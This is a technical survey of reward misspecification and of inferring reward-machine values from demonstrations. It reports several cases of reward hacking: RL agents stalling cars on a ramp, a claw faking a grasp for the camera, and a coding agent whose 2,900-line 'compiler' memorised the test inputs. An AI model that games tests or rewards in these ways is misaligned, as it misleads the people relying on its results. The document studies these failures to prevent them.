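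### More capable agents

A flaw in a reward does no damage until an agent exploits it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents exploit more flaws. They used simulations of road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each simulation, they defined a true reward, which represents what the designer wants, and one or more flawed substitutes, for nine proxy rewards in total. They trained agents on the proxy rewards, scored them on the true rewards, and varied the size of the agents' neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude.

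In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more proxy reward but less true reward, and in four of these the drop was sudden. In one traffic simulation, where cars had to merge onto a highway, the true reward depended on commute times and the proxy was average speed. Smaller networks merged the cars they controlled with little disruption. Larger networks kept those cars stopped on the ramp, which raised average speed because the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down.

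Pan and colleagues sorted their proxies by the kind of error:

| Error in the proxy | Proxies | Less true reward with larger networks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right quantities, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | Penalty for changing lanes too small |
| A different quantity | 4 | 3 | Average speed instead of commute time |
| Right kind of quantity, measured in too few places | 1 | 1 | Speed only near the merge |

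Wrong weights did the least damage here, although in Riverraid, longer training with wrong weights also lowered the true reward after an initial rise. Nine hand-built cases are too few to establish a general rule. What counts as damage also depends on which true reward is chosen. In the insulin case, the larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but at a higher cost, which would not count as damage for a patient who cared only about health.

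In most of the cases Pan and colleagues studied, proxy and true reward were positively correlated, even for the fully trained agents. A designer may therefore miss the flaw even after checking that a reward tracks the task on ordinary behaviour. They also warned that true reward can drop suddenly, with little advance sign. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, have since found an early sign of reward hacking in language models. They probed how well a model could predict what a flawed grader would accept and reason about the grader's gaps. The resulting score predicted when reward hacking would set in and how severe it would be, while visible cases were still rare.

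Newer evidence on capability is mixed. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks with tests they could run, then applied hidden tests that combined the same features. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden ones, the reverse of the trend in Pan and colleagues' simulations, though even the strongest showed a gap between visible and hidden test results. But the gap includes honest failures, since an agent that tries to build the whole system and cannot will also fail the hidden tests, which may be why weaker models look worse. Some cases were plain exploits, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. The gap also widened with task size, its 90th percentile growing by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code.

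### Errors in structure, labels and values

A reward machine can have errors in its structure (its nodes and transitions), its labels or its reward values. Dharna and colleagues describe a case from the strategy game StarCraft II that amounts to a structural error. The designers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some enemies' shields regenerate, so the agents let the shields recover and attacked again instead of killing the units. Written as a reward machine, this reward has a single node, where the same event earns a reward every time. Adding nodes that record which shields have already fallen would remove the incentive without changing any reward value. In the door example, two nodes are enough to reward only the first opening.

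In another of their cases, the labels were wrong. A simulated robot claw had to grasp an object, and a person watching through one camera judged whether it had succeeded. The robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. Any reward machine with an "object grasped" label based on this view would have failed in the same way, however good its structure and values. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

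The food-and-water study isolates errors in the reward values. Its four conditions were fixed and correctly detected, and they were sufficient for the task, since the plain reward uses the same four. Participants only had to choose the numbers, and 16 of 30 chose them wrongly. Zhou and Li's method sets these numbers so that a person doesn't have to.

### What inference can and cannot repair

Demonstrations should help in choosing reward values. People tend to overlook how rewards accumulate, whereas inverse reinforcement learning compares Q-values, which include all later rewards. In the door example, suppose the machine has a single node and the reward for opening the door is unknown. An expert who opens the door once and walks on to the goal provides evidence that the reward is below 0.014, because at any higher value an optimal expert would have stayed at the door. An algorithm could therefore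 reject the designer's 0.05 without anyone adding up the rewards by hand.

But the algorithm assumes that the machine's structure is right, and here it is not. The designer wanted to reward only the first opening, which one node cannot express. The inferred value prevents reward hacking through the loop, but it is now so small that it hardly guides a learner towards the goal, so learning is slow.

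An error in the labels is harder to notice. In every demonstration of a real grasp, the claw also appears to hold the object. The label "appears grasped" therefore fits the expert's behaviour perfectly, so the inference gives it a high value, and the learner can still discover the trick with the camera. The inference also needs a model of how the expert chooses actions, and if that model is wrong, the inferred values will be too.

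*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) treats learned and hand-written rewards alike. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one on the behaviour of some base policy. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. Learned rewards often fail on behaviour unlike their training data, and further training tends to lead the agent to such behaviour. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) uses a stricter definition. As Laidlaw and colleagues read it, only a rescaled copy of the true reward is safe from hacking, so no realistic inference would produce a safe reward.

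Their remedy penalises the agent for visiting states and taking actions at different rates from the base policy. They estimate the difference with a discriminator, much as GAIL does, and the penalty improved true reward in all the environments they tested. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent against the worst reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In five environments, this gave better worst-case returns than the earlier penalty. Their guarantee covers only policies that keep to states and actions the base policy also visits, because the correlation does not constrain the true reward elsewhere. If the base policy were known only from a few demonstrations, this limit would confine the learner almost entirely to the expert's path.

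## Symbolic reward machines with unknown values

Zhou and Li find ordinary reward machines cumbersome for complex tasks, so they extend them to symbolic reward machines, in which the engineer can use counters and formulas and leave numbers blank for the algorithm to infer.

### Guards, reward terms and holes

A symbolic reward machine has a finite set of nodes, including an initial node and accepting nodes that end the task. Its transitions are rules of the form (u, ψ, r, u′). If the machine is at node u and the condition ψ holds, it outputs the reward r and moves to node u′. Zhou and Li call ψ the guard of the rule.

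In a simple reward machine, the guard tests the current label and r is a fixed number. In a symbolic one, the guard and r can both be functions of the whole trajectory so far. A guard might be "the agent has just opened a door, and has opened at most three in total", and a reward might be "0.5, minus 0.1 for each door opened". If no guard holds, the machine stays at its node and outputs 0. At most one guard may hold at a time, so there is only one possible next node.

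A hole is a number that the engineer leaves unknown, written ?₁, ?₂ and so on. Holes can appear in guards as well as in rewards, so an unknown number can affect both when the machine outputs a reward and how large that reward is.

The product with the environment becomes much larger, because a guard may refer to any earlier step and each product state must therefore contain the entire trajectory as well as the node. The learner receives neither of these, only the environment's usual observations and the reward, so it needs its own memory, such as a recurrent neural network, for anything else. QRM's counterfactual updates require access to the machine, so the learner cannot use them.

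*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* uses the same name for a narrower formalism, in which guards test only the current environment state and rewards are constants. It criticises Zhou and Li's version as over-complicated and correctly points out that, in theory, a suitable reward function would make their machine unnecessary. A symbolic machine with a single node can already output any reward that a function of the trajectory can compute, including one that grows each time the agent opens a door, which no ordinary reward machine can express, so additional nodes only make the machine easier for a person to write.

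### The filling-in problem

Zhou and Li's problem, which they call concretization, has four parts:

- a symbolic reward machine L with holes
- a space H of values that the holes may take, which in their experiments is all real numbers
- a symbolic constraint c, a condition that the values must satisfy
- a set E of demonstrations

A symbolic constraint mentions only holes, for example ?₆ + ?₇ ≤ 0, so an algorithm can check it without looking at any trajectory. Write L_h for the machine with the values h in its holes, and L_h(τ) for the total reward it outputs along a trajectory τ, without discounting. A solution h has to satisfy c, and for every policy π it must also satisfy

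average of L_h(τ) over the demonstrations ≥ expected L_h(τ) under π.

This condition requires the expert to earn at least as much as any policy could. Zhou and Li take it from Ng and Russell. Setting every hole to 0 satisfies it, a weakness it shares with the original. The symbolic constraints do not exclude this answer, because all of them allow equality. The condition cannot select an answer alone, so the inference algorithm relies instead on how well the rewards help to distinguish the expert's trajectories from the learner's.

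Taken literally, the condition also requires that the expert make no mistakes. If the expert needlessly closes a door even once, that could rule out a sensible penalty for closing doors, so an algorithm that works with real demonstrations has to use an approximate solution.

### The KeyCorridor machine

Zhou and Li explain their approach with KeyCorridor, a task from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The target, a ball, is in a locked room, and the key is in another room. In their conference talk, they give the order of events as opening doors, picking up the key, unlocking the door, dropping the key and picking up the target. The agent has to drop the key because it can carry only one object. It sees at most the 7 × 7 tiles in front of it, walls and closed doors block its view, and the layout changes from one episode to the next. The environment itself rewards the agent only for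 picking up the target.

The machine has three working nodes and an end node:

- "Before finding key" is the initial node. Opening doors can earn a reward here, and picking up the key leads to the next node.
- "Before unlocking" again rewards opening doors, within limits, and penalises dropping the key. Unlocking the door leads to the next node.
- "After unlocking" rewards dropping the key and penalises picking it up again. Picking up the target ends the task.

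The table lists the machine's eight holes, numbered as in Zhou and Li's appendix, with their constraints in words. A value of zero counts as both a reward and a penalty.

| Event | Hole | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the target | ?₁ | A reward, at least as large as every other value |
| Picking up the key | ?₂ | A reward |
| Dropping the key after using it | ?₃ | A reward |
| Unlocking the door | ?₄ | A reward |
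| Opening a door | ?₅ | A reward; together with the size of the penalty for closing a door, at most the reward for picking up the key |
| Dropping the key before using it | ?₆ | A penalty, at least as large as the reward for picking up the key |
| Picking up the key after using it | ?₇ | A penalty, at least as large as the reward for dropping it after use |
| Closing a door | ?₈ | A penalty |

The constraints on ?₆ and ?₇ prevent an agent from accumulating reward in a loop. If picking up the key gave a reward of 0.3 and dropping it gave a penalty of only 0.1, an agent could gain 0.2 every two moves by repeatedly doing both.

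### Paying for doors in advance

The agent has to open doors to find the key, so a reward for opening them would help it learn. But Zhou and Li see no single value that works well for every opening. With a penalty, the agent explores too little, and with a positive reward, it may keep looking for doors to open instead of finishing the task. The engineer could instead specify the route, but that is cumbersome and does not carry over to other layouts.

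Their machine treats the reward for opening a door as an advance on the reward for finding the key. Let n be the number of times the agent has opened a door before finding the key, including the current one. The machine pays ?₅ for the opening only if

n(?₈ − ?₅) + ?₂ > 0.

When the agent picks up the key, the machine pays ?₂ − k?₅, where k is the number of openings it has already paid for. (The paper prints ?₃ in this deduction, but its explanation makes sense only with ?₅.)

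Suppose finding the key is worth 0.5, opening a door 0.1 and closing one −0.05, which satisfies the constraints in the table. The guard becomes 0.5 − 0.15n > 0, so the machine pays for the first three openings. Compare it with a plain machine that has the same values but no counters:

| Behaviour | Plain machine | Symbolic machine |
|---|---|---|
| Open two doors, then pick up the key | 0.70 | 0.50 |
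| Open three doors, then pick up the key | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Open one door 20 times, closing it 19 times, then pick up the key | 1.55 | −0.45 |
| Open one door 20 times, closing it 19 times, and never find the key | 1.05 | −0.65 |

In the plain machine, an agent gains 0.05 each time it closes a door and opens it again, so its total reward grows the longer it continues. In the symbolic machine, an agent that finds the key loses all the reward it received for opening doors. Extra openings therefore add nothing to its total, and each closing still subtracts 0.05.

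The guard includes the penalty ?₈ so that, while the machine rewards door openings, finding the key remains the better source of reward even for an agent that wastes many moves. The guard can be rearranged as ?₂ + n?₈ > n?₅, where the left side is the total reward for closing doors n times and then finding the key, and the right side is the total reward for opening doors n times. In the example, the key still brings 0.2 after three rewarded openings.

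This resembles potential-based shaping, with a potential that rises by 0.1 at each rewarded opening and returns to zero when the agent finds the key. Exact shaping would also subtract a small amount at every step between the early reward and the key, and it would deduct the early reward if the episode ended without the key. Here the agent keeps up to 0.3 in that case. With discounting, it also gains slightly because the reward comes early and is deducted later. Neither gain can exceed 0.3, however long the episode lasts.

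Once the values are known, an ordinary reward machine could replace the symbolic one. It would need four nodes in place of the initial node, for zero, one, two, and three or more openings, with key rewards of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. But the number of nodes depends on the values. If the reward for opening a door were 0.12 instead of 0.1, the guard would fail at the third opening (0.5 − 0.51), and three nodes would be enough. An engineer who does not yet know the values therefore cannot draw the ordinary machine, but can draw the symbolic one because it does not fix the limit in advance.

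In Abbeel and Ng's method, the total reward is a weighted sum of features, so it changes smoothly with the weights. But ?₅ is a hole in a guard, so a small change in its value can remove the reward for the third door entirely. Zhou and Li therefore cannot adjust the values by following the gradient of the machine's rewards, and their algorithm samples candidate values instead.

### Hand-set and inferred values

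To show that the values matter, Zhou and Li trained agents on four versions of the KeyCorridor reward and scored all the agents by the environment's own reward. They first set the values by hand: 1 for picking up the target, 0.5 for unlocking the door, and 0.1 each for opening a door and for dropping the key after unlocking. Closing a door and picking up the key again after unlocking were each worth -0.1, and the remaining two values were 0.

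| Machine | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reward machine | Set by hand | No success after five million steps |
| Symbolic reward machine | The same | Better |
| Symbolic reward machine | Revised by hand: 0.1 for picking up the key, 0 for dropping it after unlocking | Better still |
| Symbolic reward machine | Inferred from demonstrations | Best |

The paper's numbering makes one of the hand-set values ambiguous. The 0.1 for dropping the key is assigned to ?₆, which the appendix defines as the value for dropping the key *before* using it. On that numbering, the hand-set machine rewarded a mistake and broke one of the constraints. But the main text describes a reward for dropping the key after unlocking the door, and it gives ?₆ + ?₇ ≤ 0 as an example of a constraint, which would be pointless if both values were already penalties. The main text and the appendix probably number the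 holes differently, in which case the hand-set values did not reward dropping an unused key.

Under either numbering, the hand-set values appear to break the constraint on opening doors. The reward for opening and the penalty for closing add up to 0.2, while the key is worth 0, or 0.1 after the revision. If the machine in this comparison used the guard from the appendix, the guard failed at the first door, because −0.2 + 0 and −0.2 + 0.1 are both negative. The symbolic machine would then have given no reward for opening doors before the agent found the key. Its advantage over the plain machine would have come partly from withholding that reward, and the comparison would provide little evidence about the system of advances.

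The first two rows differ only in the machine and the last three only in the values, so the comparison separates the two effects. But no run combines the plain machine with inferred values, so it is unclear how much the counters matter once the values are good. Two hand-set attempts are also a weak baseline, since an engineer who tried more might have found better values. Still, the constraints alone were not enough. In a larger version of KeyCorridor, agents trained with random values that satisfied every constraint made no progress.

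### Reward programs

Zhou and Li had already combined holes, constraints and demonstrations in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (2021). In their method, the engineer writes a partial program instead of drawing a machine. They call this partial program a sketch, a term from research on automatic programming. The completed program takes a trajectory and returns a reward for each step. Zhou and Li argued that automata are cumbersome to design and hard to understand when large. A program can also imitate any reward machine by storing the current node in a variable. The symbolic reward machine brings back explicit nodes but keeps the program's ability to compute with the whole trajectory.

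The introductory example is DoorKey, a simpler task in which the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. The program has five holes, one each for reaching the goal, unlocking the door, closing it, picking up the key and dropping the key. It penalises closing the door only until the accumulated penalties would exceed the reward for unlocking it. If the reward for unlocking is 0.5 and the penalty for each closing is 0.1, the penalties stop after about five closings. Without this limit, an agent that has not yet learned the task might collect so many penalties near the door that it learns to avoid it.

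The KeyCorridor program has almost the same constraints as the later machine, but it records the position of every door the agent has opened and rewards only the first opening of each, up to a limit. The machine's counter, as Zhou and Li describe it, treats opening one door three times the same as opening three doors. In both designs, the values set how many openings can earn a reward. Zhou and Li note that this lets a finished program work in larger environments, provided the number of doors does not change too much.

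The two papers define a solution differently. A reward program is a solution if making each trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, as in maximum-entropy IRL, reproduces the expert's distribution. Unless the expert acts at random, this rules out the all-zero reward, which the later definition allows. But an exact solution may not exist, because the engineer's sketch may not contain a program that fits the expert. Zhou and Li acknowledge this and relax the requirement in their algorithm.

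*Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, the version Zhou and Li published in 2022, also explains why an engineer cannot choose the right reward values from a diagram of the task alone. Rewarding intermediate stages helps when success is rare, but it can also mislead the agent, because the usefulness of a stage depends on how the environment behaves. Suppose an agent can try to finish a task directly, with a 5% chance of success, or go through an intermediate stage, with a 50% chance of reaching it and then a 5% chance of finishing. The direct route is twice as likely to succeed (5% against 2.5%), but an engineer who rewards the intermediate stage as progress may cause the agent to spend much of its training on the worse route. Demonstrations can help because an expert who knows the environment will tend to take the direct route.

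### What the designer has already supplied

On KeyCorridor, the designer supplies most of the solution before inference starts. The nodes give the order of the stages. The rules for doors encode that the agent must search for the key by opening doors, and that it should not search forever. Someone has also programmed detectors for each event, which distinguish opening a door from unlocking one. The constraints determine whether each of the eight values is a reward or a penalty, and which must outweigh others. Inference only has to find the eight values within these limits from the demonstrations.

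Zhou and Li acknowledge the human effort this takes and compare it with that of hierarchical reinforcement learning, and both of their papers name reducing it as future work. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* criticises this effort, since the user has to supply a new structure for every environment and task. In the method's favour, the machine does not specify which room to search or how to walk there, and no fixed route would work because the layouts vary. The learner still has to find out how to move, how to search and what to remember.

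ObstructedMaze, the most demanding of the three tasks, needed far more from the designer. Its keys are inside boxes, balls block its locked doors, and the agent must find a target ball. The machine has only two working nodes, so nearly all the knowledge is in the guards and formulas, which contain twelve holes. When the agent unlocks a door, one version of the machine searches the trajectory for four steps that led to it: when the agent opened the box that held the right key, last picked up that key, last picked up the ball that blocked the door, and last dropped a ball. It then cancels the rewards for handling boxes, keys and balls since the previous unlocking and rewards only those four steps.

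To do this, the machine rewrites rewards in the learner's stored experience. This goes beyond Zhou and Li's definition, in which a machine outputs a reward only for the latest step. The designer must also know in advance which earlier actions deserve credit for opening a door, which a learning algorithm would normally have to work out for itself. Zhou and Li wrote three versions of this machine, two of which don't look back, so the structure took some trial and error even with the values left to inference.

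## Hierarchical Bayesian inference of the unknown values

After an engineer has drawn the machine and written its constraints, Zhou and Li fill in the holes with numbers, keeping the machine's nodes and transitions fixed. They do this by training three components in rotation: the learner's policy, a neural network f that scores individual steps, and a sampler q that proposes hole values. In each round, according to their conference talk, they train f to distinguish the demonstrations from the learner's trajectories, adjust q to match f, and train the policy on the most likely rewards under q.

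### Two obstacles to a direct fit

An adversarial method could use the machine's own rewards to distinguish expert from learner and improve the hole values by following the gradient. One obstacle is that the machine is not differentiable with respect to its holes. For example, the KeyCorridor machine with 0.5 for finding the key and −0.05 for closing a door rewards opening a third door only while the reward per opening is below 0.1167. When the reward per opening rises past this limit, the number of rewarded openings drops from three to two, and their total reward falls from 0.35 to 0.23. The derivative is positive on both sides of the limit, so it does not indicate the drop.

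The other obstacle is that the reward machine scores whole trajectories, while the discriminators of adversarial IRL score individual state-action pairs. Opening a door can earn a reward the first time but not the twentieth, even if the agent sees the same tiles and takes the same action.

Sampling the hole values avoids differentiating through the machine. Zhou and Li score individual steps with a recurrent network, f, which can carry information from earlier steps. The machine then only has to agree with f.

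### From hole values to source labels

In ordinary Bayesian IRL, the data are the expert's actions. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the framework can use any model of the expert, and that each model gives a different likelihood. Zhou and Li's likelihood differs more from the usual one because their data are labels that record whether each step came from the expert or the learner. These labels are always correct because the source of each trajectory is known. We call them source labels to distinguish them from the event labels that a reward machine takes as input.

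This idea comes from Bayesian GAIL, which Jeon, Seo and Kim (2018) developed in *A Bayesian Approach to Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* to reduce the number of environment steps that GAIL needs. They treat the discriminator's weights as unknown and condition on the event that every source label is correct. The posterior probability of a set of weights is then proportional to its prior probability times the probability that a discriminator with those weights labels everything correctly. Ordinary GAIL is a special case in which the prior is flat and the discriminator update searches for the single set of weights that maximises a lower bound on this probability.

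Zhou and Li place the machine beneath the discriminator, which gives a model with four layers:

| Layer | Symbol | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hole values | h | A flat prior over all values that satisfy the constraints |
| Machine reward | mₜ(h) | The completed machine, run on the trajectory up to step t |
| Latent reward | zₜ | The machine reward plus normally distributed noise with variance 1 |
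| Source label | "expert" or "learner" | The discriminator, applied to zₜ and the learner's policy |

"Hierarchical" refers to this stack of unknowns, each depending on the one above it. Inference starts from the correct source labels at the bottom and works up to the latent rewards that would explain them, then to the hole values that would produce such rewards.

The noise makes the third layer useful because it lets the latent rewards move away from the machine's output towards values that separate expert from learner, with a penalty that grows with the distance. Without the noise, the hole values would completely determine the discriminator, and a badly filled machine would be a bad discriminator with no indication of how to improve.

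### What the discriminator measures

The discriminator comes from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017):

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)).

Here π is the learner's policy, and D is the estimated probability that the step came from the expert. If exp(f) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, the formula is Bayes' rule with equal prior odds on expert and learner. Suppose the learner picks one of four moves at random, so that π = 0.25:

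| f | exp(f) | D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| ln 0.25 ≈ −1.39 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

An action the expert always takes is four times as likely to have come from the expert as from this learner. When both take the action equally often, D is one half.

*Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) compares the two discriminator formulas and shows that GAIL's has 1 in place of π(a | s). This matters at the end of training, when the learner behaves like the expert and D is one half everywhere. In GAIL's form, f must then be 0 for every action, so it retains no information about the reward. With π(a | s) in the denominator, f converges to log π_E, the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities.

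Zhou and Li write that f then equals the reward for which the expert is optimal. If optimality includes a bonus for randomness, f is one such reward, because the average of log π_E in each state exactly cancels the bonus and the expert gains nothing by behaving differently. But f need not be the reward the expert was pursuing. In the cleaning robot's grid, f for a nearly flawless expert is close to 0 on all three moves to the charger, although only the last move earns a reward. Gleave and Toyer show that the best f is the soft advantage, which compares the value of an action, including all later rewards, with the overall value of the state. They also show that training this discriminator is connected to maximum-entropy IRL, but only when actions have deterministic outcomes and f is already an advantage.

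The machine is therefore fitted to advantages, so its hole values should be read as advantages too. Log-probabilities are never positive, but the machine outputs 0 on most steps and positive numbers on good ones. Zhou and Li therefore have the sampler draw one extra number, which shifts the machine's outputs when they are compared with f. The paper is unclear about the exact form of the shift, but moving every output down by the same amount has the effect it describes. Suppose f averages −0.1 on steps where the agent picks up the key and −1.1 on steps without any event. The closest fit then has a shift of 1.1 and a value of 1.0 for the key.

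So for a hole that appears only as a reward, the inferred value measures how much more typical of the expert a step with that event is than an ordinary step. This can mislead when, for example, an expert closes every door, because closing doors then looks typical and the closest fit would reward it. The constraint that closing a door is a penalty prevents this.

### Deriving the bound

Let Y be the event that every source label is right. For given hole values, its probability is an average over the demonstrations and the learner's trajectories, and over the latent rewards z that the noise could produce:

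p(Y | h) = average over trajectories of ∫ p(Y | z) p(z | h) dz.

The algorithm requires the logarithm of this average, which is awkward to estimate from samples. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so the algorithm can raise this lower bound instead. For probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the average of the logarithms is about −0.92, and the logarithm of the average is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The first use of the inequality moves the average over trajectories outside the logarithm.

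The integral over z remains. Drawing z around the machine's outputs would be wasteful early on, when the hole values are poor and few draws would explain the labels. Here f comes in. Zhou and Li draw z from a normal distribution centred on f's outputs, p(z | f), and correct for the substitution by weighting each draw by p(z | h)/p(z | f). This is importance sampling. A second use of Jensen's inequality gives

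log ∫ p(Y | z) p(z | h) dz ≥ E[log p(Y | z)] − E[log (p(z | f) / p(z | h))],

where both averages are over draws from p(z | f). The first term is the usual adversarial objective with noise added to f. Call it J_adv. It adds up log D over the expert's steps and log(1 − D) over the learner's. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p(z | f) to p(z | h), a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

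For normal distributions with variance 1, this divergence has a simple form. At one step, the logarithm of the ratio is

½(z − m)² − ½(z − f)².

If z = f + ε, the average of (z − m)² is (f − m)² + 1, and the average of (z − f)² is 1. Half their difference is ½(f − m)², which is the penalty for the step. If f is −0.2 and the machine's shifted output is −1, the penalty is 0.32. Fitting the machine to f is therefore ordinary least squares, which is why the averages in the key example give the closest fit. The variance of 1 is a choice, and a variance of 0.25 would make every penalty four times as large.

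Zhou and Li say that they add the same ε to every reward in a trajectory. Taken literally, that would break this step, because unless f and the machine differed by a constant, the two distributions would not overlap and the divergence would be infinite. The squared error requires independent noise at each time step. J_adv is the same either way, since it is a sum of averages over single time steps.

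The last layer is the hole values themselves. The sampler q is an approximation to their posterior distribution, and the standard variational bound is

log p(Y) ≥ E[log p(Y | h)] − KL(q ‖ p),

with h drawn from q and p the prior set by the constraints. Putting the pieces together,

log p(Y) ≥ J_adv(f) − J_soft(q, f) − KL(q ‖ p),

where J_soft is the average, over trajectories and hole values drawn from q, of ½ Σₜ (fₜ − mₜ(h))². The first term rewards telling expert from learner, the second penalises disagreement between f and the machine, and the third penalises hole values that the prior excludes.

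In the appendix, Zhou and Li give the divergence from the prior a plus sign in one line and a minus sign in the next. The minus sign is correct, and it also appears in the corresponding formula for their 2021 reward programs.

### Algorithm 1, line by line

Line 1 of the algorithm starts a loop, and each pass runs as follows. Here θ denotes the weights of f and ω denotes the weights of the sampler.

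- **Line 2.** Run the current policy and record a batch of trajectories.
- **Line 3.** Fill the holes with the most likely values under q and compute the machine's reward at every recorded step.
- **Line 4.** Improve the policy on these rewards with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much one update can change the policy.
- **Line 5.** Draw K = 16 sets of hole values from q.
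- **Line 6.** Compute f on every step of the demonstrations and the new trajectories, and add noise.
- **Line 7.** Update f by θ ← θ + α∇[J_adv − J_soft], with α = 0.001.
- **Line 8.** Update the sampler by ω ← ω − β∇[J_soft + ηJ_con − 0.01H(q)], with β = 0.0003 and η = 10⁸. J_con is a penalty for broken constraints and H(q) is the entropy of q, which keeps the sampler from narrowing too fast.

Lines 7 and 8 above treat both J_soft and J_con as losses, so their signs differ from the printed ones. The main text defines J_soft as a loss to minimise, but the printed updates add its gradient, which would drive f away from the machine and the hole values away from f. The printed updates are right if J_soft and J_con are already negated, as the last line of the appendix assumes.

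The updates to f and the machine affect each other. Suppose that at one step of a demonstration the learner's probability is 0.25 and the machine's shifted output is −1.39, so a discriminator using the machine alone would give 0.5. Ignoring noise and all other steps, line 7 raises f to about −0.99, where D is 0.60. Beyond that point, the penalty for disagreeing with the machine would grow faster than log D. Line 8 then changes the hole values to bring the machine's output closer to −0.99, which lets f rise further in the next round. If no hole affects this step, the machine's output stays the same and the disagreement remains.

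The sampler uses a small neural network to output the mean and variance of a normal distribution for each hole. The network's input is always the same list of twenty ones, so the network is only an indirect way of storing its outputs. For KeyCorridor it outputs 17 numbers: eight means, eight variances and the shift. Line 3 uses the means, because the mean of a normal distribution is also its most likely value.

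**The score-function update.** To improve the sampler without differentiating the machine, line 8 uses the identity

∇J_soft ≈ (1/K) Σₖ loss(hₖ) ∇log q(hₖ),

where loss(hₖ) is the squared error of the machine with the k-th set of values. (The 2022 paper omits the summation sign, which the 2021 paper includes.) The formula needs only the machine's outputs. Take a machine with one hole, and suppose f calls for a value of 1 while the sampler has mean 0 and variance 1. Two draws of 1 and −1 have losses of 0 and ½ × 2² = 2. For a normal distribution with variance 1, the gradient of log q with respect to the mean is the draw minus the mean, so the estimate is ½(0 × 1 + 2 × (−1)) = −1. Descending this gradient raises the mean towards 1. In this case the estimate equals the exact gradient, but with other draws it can be far off, which is why the algorithm averages over 16.

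Sampling also smooths the jumps in the loss that guards cause. Suppose the rewards for the key and for closing a door are again fixed at 0.5 and −0.05, and the reward for opening a door has a standard deviation of 0.02. When the mean of that reward is 0.10, the machine gives a reward for a third door in about 80% of draws. When the mean is 0.12, it does so in 43%. The average loss changes gradually with the mean, although the loss for each draw still jumps.

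**The constraint penalty.** Strictly, the divergence from the prior in the bound is infinite whenever q gives any probability to forbidden values, and a normal distribution always does. Zhou and Li therefore check only whether the mean satisfies the constraints. They write each constraint as u(h) ≤ 0, where u is a linear function of the holes. For the rule that dropping an unused key must lose at least as much reward as picking it up gains, u is ?₂ + ?₆. With means of 0.5 and −0.45, u is 0.05, so the constraint is broken. The penalty is −log(1 − σ(max(u, 0))), where σ is the logistic function. It stays at 0.69 while the constraint holds and rises with an initial slope of one half once it breaks. This slope is multiplied by 10⁸, so it outweighs everything else in the update. Some of the 16 draws may still break constraints, but the policy never trains on them.

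Evaluating 16 completed machines on every trajectory would be slow because some of them search the entire history. Zhou and Li therefore first evaluate the parts with no unknown values, such as the count of doors opened so far, and then insert each set of values into the result.

The 2021 method for reward programs also used a sampler and a neural reward function, but fitted the sampler differently. Zhou and Li searched for programs whose high-reward trajectories a discriminator would misclassify as the expert's. They estimated this from the learner's trajectories, weighting each one by the exponential of its total reward, divided by its probability under the learner's policy. If two equally probable trajectories have total rewards of 1 and 6, the second has about 148 times the weight of the first, so a single trajectory can determine the estimate. The 2022 method uses a squared error, which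 needs no such weights.

Zhou and Li prove that, when the learner already matches the expert, f = log π_E remains a stationary point even with noise added to f, because the effects of ε and −ε cancel. This does not show that Algorithm 1 reaches that point. The theorem concerns a learner trained to defeat the discriminator, whereas line 4 trains it on the machine's rewards. A machine that rewards a few events can only approximate log π_E, and a policy trained on the approximation may not end up behaving like the expert.

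### How far the method is Bayesian

The method uses Bayes' rule to combine a prior over the hole values with a likelihood, and approximates the resulting posterior with a distribution q. It doesn't compute a posterior over the machine's structure, which is a separate and harder problem. Even for the hole values, q is a poor measure of uncertainty.

Extra demonstrations do not make q narrower, because Zhou and Li's likelihood averages over demonstrations, whereas ordinary Bayesian IRL multiplies the probabilities of all observed choices. Ninety more demonstrations just like the first ten would leave both the bound and the best spread for q unchanged. More demonstrations would improve the estimate only by covering situations that the first ten missed.

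The entropy weight narrows q further. Suppose a hole is the reward for an event that occurs n times in total across a demonstration and a learner's trajectory. The bound is highest when the sampler's variance for that hole is 1/n. Line 8 weights entropy by 0.01 instead of 1, so if the other terms keep their scale, the best variance becomes 0.01/n. The standard deviation is then a tenth of what the model implies.

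The likelihood also depends on the learner's current policy, through π in the discriminator. The posterior that q approximates therefore shifts whenever line 4 changes the policy, whereas in ordinary Bayesian IRL the posterior depends only on the demonstrations and the model. Because q is a normal distribution with a separate variance for each hole, it cannot represent the multiple peaks that posteriors over rewards typically have, or trade-offs between two values.

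None of this affects the policy much, because the policy trains only on the means of q. Training on the means does little harm when the machine's only holes are reward amounts, because its output is then linear in the hole values. Its reward at the mean values therefore equals its average reward over q, which is the right reward to train on to maximize expected return. When there are holes in guards, the two rewards differ. In the door example, the machine at its mean values gives a reward of 0.10 for the third door, but the average reward over all draws is 0.074, since about a fifth of the draws give no reward. Without the rest of q, the learner also cannot be cautious where the values are uncertain, and the algorithm cannot identify which further demonstration would help most.

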